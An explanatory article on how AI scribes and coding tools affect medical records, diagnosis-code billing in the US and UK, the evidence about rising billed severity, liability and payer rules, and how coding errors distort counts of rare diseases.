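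The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* covers a warning from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, that patients are often the ones who notice these errors. In one of Healthwatch's cases, an AI scribe turned a test result of "null demyelination" into demyelination, a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. But patients can only notice errors they can see and understand. Someone with diabetes would find nothing odd in an invitation to an eye screening, even if their record gave the wrong type of diabetes.

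If the model had written E11.99, which does not exist, the insurer's software would have rejected the claim. Hospital staff would then have looked into it, which would have taken some time and delayed the payment. The software accepts E11.9 because it is on the official list, so a low rate of rejected claims is weak evidence that a hospital's codes are right.

### How codes set payments

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals a fixed sum for most admissions, and many private insurers do the same. Software assigns each admission to a diagnosis-related group (DRG) using the main diagnosis, the procedures and the secondary diagnoses. Many groups have a higher tier for patients with complications or other significant conditions, and some have another for major ones. In simplified form,

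payment = hospital's base rate × weight of the DRG

With an invented base rate of $10,000 and weights of 1.0 for the lower tier and 1.4 for the next, one secondary code that counts as a complication adds $4,000 to the payment. A second code of the same rank adds nothing, because the admission is already in the higher tier. D62 (anaemia after acute blood loss) counts as a complication but E11.9 does not, so the false diabetes code would leave this payment unchanged.

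The diabetes code matters more under risk adjustment. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a monthly sum for each member, which rises with a risk score based on age, sex and diagnoses. If the base payment were $1,000 a month and diabetes added 0.15 to the score, E11.9 would bring the insurer an extra $1,800 a year. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) explain in *Policy brief* that doctors and hospitals share in this money only if their contracts with the insurer provide for it. For office visits, doctors usually bill one of five levels of complexity, and a more detailed note can justify a higher level.

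Random errors that raise or lower payments would roughly cancel out across many claims, but financial incentives can prevent this even if the software has no bias. Suppose that 100 of a tool's wrong codes each raise a payment by $1,000 and another 100 each lower one by the same amount. The hospital's reviewers look hardest for lost income, so they correct 80 of the errors that lower payments and only 20 of those that raise them. The remaining errors bring the hospital a net 80 × $1,000 − 20 × $1,000 = $60,000, even though nobody intended to cheat. Insurers have the opposite incentive, so their reviews can bias payments downward.

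Such errors can be large when people do the coding. In *Hospitals Overbilled Medicare $1 Billion by Incorrectly Assigning Severe Malnutrition Diagnosis Codes*, the inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined claims from 2016 and 2017 on which a code for severe malnutrition had changed the DRG. There were 224,175 such claims, worth $3.4 billion. HHS OIG reports that hospitals had billed 82% of a random sample of 200 incorrectly. This rate does not estimate human error in general, because the auditors chose a code with a history of misuse and only claims where it affected payment.

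### Where the tools are in use

Two kinds of AI tool can affect these payments. An ambient scribe drafts the note from the audio of the consultation, while a coding tool proposes codes from the record. Some products do both.

*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) cites two surveys from 2024. In one, nearly 33% of American hospitals reported using generative AI. In the other, 60% of 43 non-profit respondents were testing or had fully deployed ambient scribes, and the figure for autonomous coding was 45%. Use has probably grown since. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that 556 clinicians at UW Health in Wisconsin now have a scribe, which has drafted 208,447 notes. The Next Web counts 27 different scribes in the English health service.

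There seems to be no published audit of how often a commercial coding tool assigns wrong codes in routine use. The available evidence comes mostly from billing data and studies of scribes.

### Have the tools raised billed severity?

Wennberg and colleagues analysed hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. They work for or with the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, which pay many of these claims. The share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals where it grew fastest, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest. The researchers chose the first group for its fast growth, so a large rise there is partly built into the comparison.

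They looked more closely at anaemia after childbirth, code D62, and compared it with blood transfusions, a common treatment for severe cases.

| Hospitals | D62, early 2022 | D62, early 2025 | Transfusion, early 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D62 grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

(All figures are shares of maternity admissions. "Early 2022" is the second quarter.)

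Wennberg and colleagues conclude that coding rose without a matching rise in care. The table also partly supports the hospitals' side. In 2022 the fast-growing hospitals coded anaemia about half as often as the others but gave transfusions about three quarters as often, which suggests that they had been missing cases. By 2025 they coded it 1.5 times as often as the others but gave transfusions at a similar rate, which suggests that they were now coding it too often. Transfusions are an imperfect test because doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron.

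An audit gives stronger evidence of overcoding. At one hospital system, the share of maternity admissions coded with D62 rose from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. The local Blue Cross plan reviewed some of these charts with an obstetrician, and fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. If that sample was typical, fewer than 5% of the system's maternity patients had the condition. But the insurer ran the audit, the hospital system was one of the most extreme in the country, and the study does not report whether the hospital system used AI.

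Wennberg and colleagues did not compare hospitals that use AI coding with hospitals that don't, so their case that AI caused the rise in billed severity rests on timing and vendors' announcements. They also cite research showing that billed severity was already rising between 2012 and 2019, well before these tools.

The insurers' cost estimates are uncertain for the same reason. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* estimates that the national cost that "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding is about $663 million for inpatients and at least $1.67 billion for outpatients. In September 2026 the association estimated that more complex coding had cost its own plans $942 million between 2023 and 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that about 70% of that came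 from secondary diagnoses, which the association considers easy for AI to detect because some depend on a single laboratory value.

Hospitals reply that their patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an ageing population, the movement of simpler cases out of hospital, and a rise of about 5% in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. The last argument is circular because the case-mix index is the average DRG weight of a hospital's admissions, and more intensive coding would raise it even if the patients had not changed.

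Vendors argue that their tools correct years of under-documentation, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. The best support is the Wisconsin trial, in which professional coders scored 6,110 notes from 66 clinicians on how well the billed ICD-10 codes agreed with the documentation. Notes drafted with the scribe averaged 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for notes written without it.

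The trial randomly assigned clinicians to start using the scribe at different times, but they chose which visits to use it for, so the two sets of notes may have come from different kinds of visit. The score also measures only whether the codes match the note, so it would miss a symptom that the scribe invented and the doctor billed for.

Results from office visits can also be read both ways. HLTH (2026) summarises an analysis of six large health systems that have adopted scribes, where the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points from 2018 to 2024. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* suggests that doctors may have under-coded before, partly from fear of breaking false-claims law. But much of that period came before ambient scribes were common, and the official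 rules for choosing a visit's level changed during it.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,565 physicians at the University of California San Francisco and compared the 698 who adopted a scribe with those who did not. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs, the units that set doctors' fees) per week, worth $3,044 a year, and saw 0.80 more patients a week. Their billing rose by 0.04 RVUs per visit. For a doctor with 20 visits a week, that adds only 0.8 RVUs, so more than half of the gain would come from extra visits. Insurers did not deny adopters' claims more often, but a denial rate would miss most codes that are valid but wrong.

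The sum is far below the $13,000 per clinician that one vendor advertises, according to Wennberg and colleagues. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the extra billing reflected more care, more accurate coding or overcoding. To find out, independent reviewers would need to audit random charts from before and after adoption against recordings of the visits, without knowing which charts came from AI users.

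Even perfectly accurate coding could raise spending. Payers set the price of each DRG tier at a time when hospitals were missing some complications. If a tool now finds every mild case, these patients move into a tier priced for sicker patients, and spending rises until payers lower the price. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) reports that participants at a January 2026 workshop generally supported such price adjustments. The institute concludes that providers' use of AI is increasing billing intensity, but acknowledges that claims data do not yet show the full effect.

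### Sign-off, liability and payers' rules

In Britain, Annie is registered as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class. Nolan reports that a clinician must review the output of such a tool before anyone acts on it or files it. If doctors rely on the output to make decisions about care, the tool may belong in Class 2a, which has stricter controls. Annie's maker, Anima Health, was seeking that registration in July 2025. In June 2025, NHS England warned doctors and hospitals that unapproved AI scribes could endanger patients and breach data protection rules. The London case shows the weakness of relying on sign-off alone, because the reviewer found the error and the wrong version still went into the record.

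In the United States, hospitals are responsible for the codes they submit, even when software proposed them. The main federal law, the False Claims Act, applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to the government, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An honest mistake does not meet that standard, but a hospital that submits a tool's codes without checking them takes a greater risk of liability. The law also covers insurers. The American Hospital Association notes that Aetna settled a federal case over upcoding (adding codes to obtain higher payments) in March 2026, and that Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare over similar allegations in May.

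Since 1 October 2025, Cigna has automatically lowered many claims for level four and five visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher level, according to Dai and colleagues. The American Hospital Association objects that some insurers cut payments in this way without reading the records. Such cuts can also affect clinics that never bought an AI tool, and the Peterson Health Technology Institute notes that these clinics are more often small, rural or independent. In 2026, legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills to restrict insurers' use of AI to make such cuts.

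Several proposed safeguards address the hospitals' tools. Dai and colleagues want health systems to disable automatic acceptance of suggested diagnoses and to compare randomly selected notes with the audio. The institute's report suggests requiring hospitals to disclose when AI helped to produce a code. Disclosure would create a record of which claims involved AI, which the insurers' studies lack.

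### Why rare diseases suffer most in the statistics

Health agencies count diseases from the same codes. If T patients have a disease, coders miss m of them and wrongly add f others, then

reported cases = T − m + f

relative error = (f − m) / T

The same number of errors distorts the count of a rare disease more than that of a common one. Suppose 100 patients have a rare disease and 100,000 have a common one. A model that has learned the common code better assigns it to 60 of the patients with the rare disease. The count of the rare disease falls by 60%, while the count of the common one rises by 0.06%. The total stays at 100,100, so checking it would not reveal the errors.

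The same number of false diagnoses can distort the count of a rare disease far more than that of a common one. In England, machines that measure haemoglobin A1c gave readings that were too high. Diagnoses of type 2 diabetes rose by 10,000 in 2024, 4% more than expected, according to Medical Brief. If a disease with 100 real cases had gained 10,000 false ones, it would have looked about a hundred times as common.

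Something similar happened in the United States, without any AI, with the code for kwashiorkor, a severe protein deficiency that mostly affects children in tropical regions during famines. American cases are rare, and Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 or over. Yet HHS OIG reports that Medicare paid $711 million in 2010 and 2011 for hospital claims that included the code.

HHS OIG's *CMS Did Not Adequately Address Discrepancies in the Coding Classification for Kwashiorkor* traces the wrong codes to a discrepancy in ICD-9-CM, the vocabulary then in use. The alphabetical index directed coders from four other malnutrition diagnoses to code 260, but the tabular list reserved that code for kwashiorkor. Auditors read the records behind 2,145 claims at 25 hospitals and found that only one patient had the disease. The wrong codes led Medicare to overpay these hospitals by just over $6 million,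 or about $2,800 per claim, and the hospitals repaid $5.7 million. HHS OIG estimates that Medicare could have saved $102 million between 2006 and 2014 if the discrepancy had been corrected immediately. The discrepancy ended in October 2015, when ICD-10-CM replaced ICD-9-CM.

A language model that took its codes from that index without checking the tabular list would have made the same mistake, so search tools help only if the material they search is accurate.

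Extremely high rates at a few hospitals first drew attention to the problem. In 2009 one California hospital reported kwashiorkor in 16% of its Medicare patients aged 65 and over, compared with a state average of 0.2%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Rising Scrutiny of Kwashiorkor Claims Places Hospitals at Risk of FCA Lawsuits*. The state average was probably also far too high.

Comparing hospitals reveals coding errors only when the hospitals make different mistakes. If most hospitals in a state used the same model, they would tend to misassign the same codes, and none would stand out. An agency that knew when the hospitals adopted the model could still look for a sudden change in a disease's count at that time. A rare disease that slowly disappeared from the records would be harder to spot than one that suddenly seemed common. No published study appears to have documented a language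 model distorting a national disease count, or to have tested for it.
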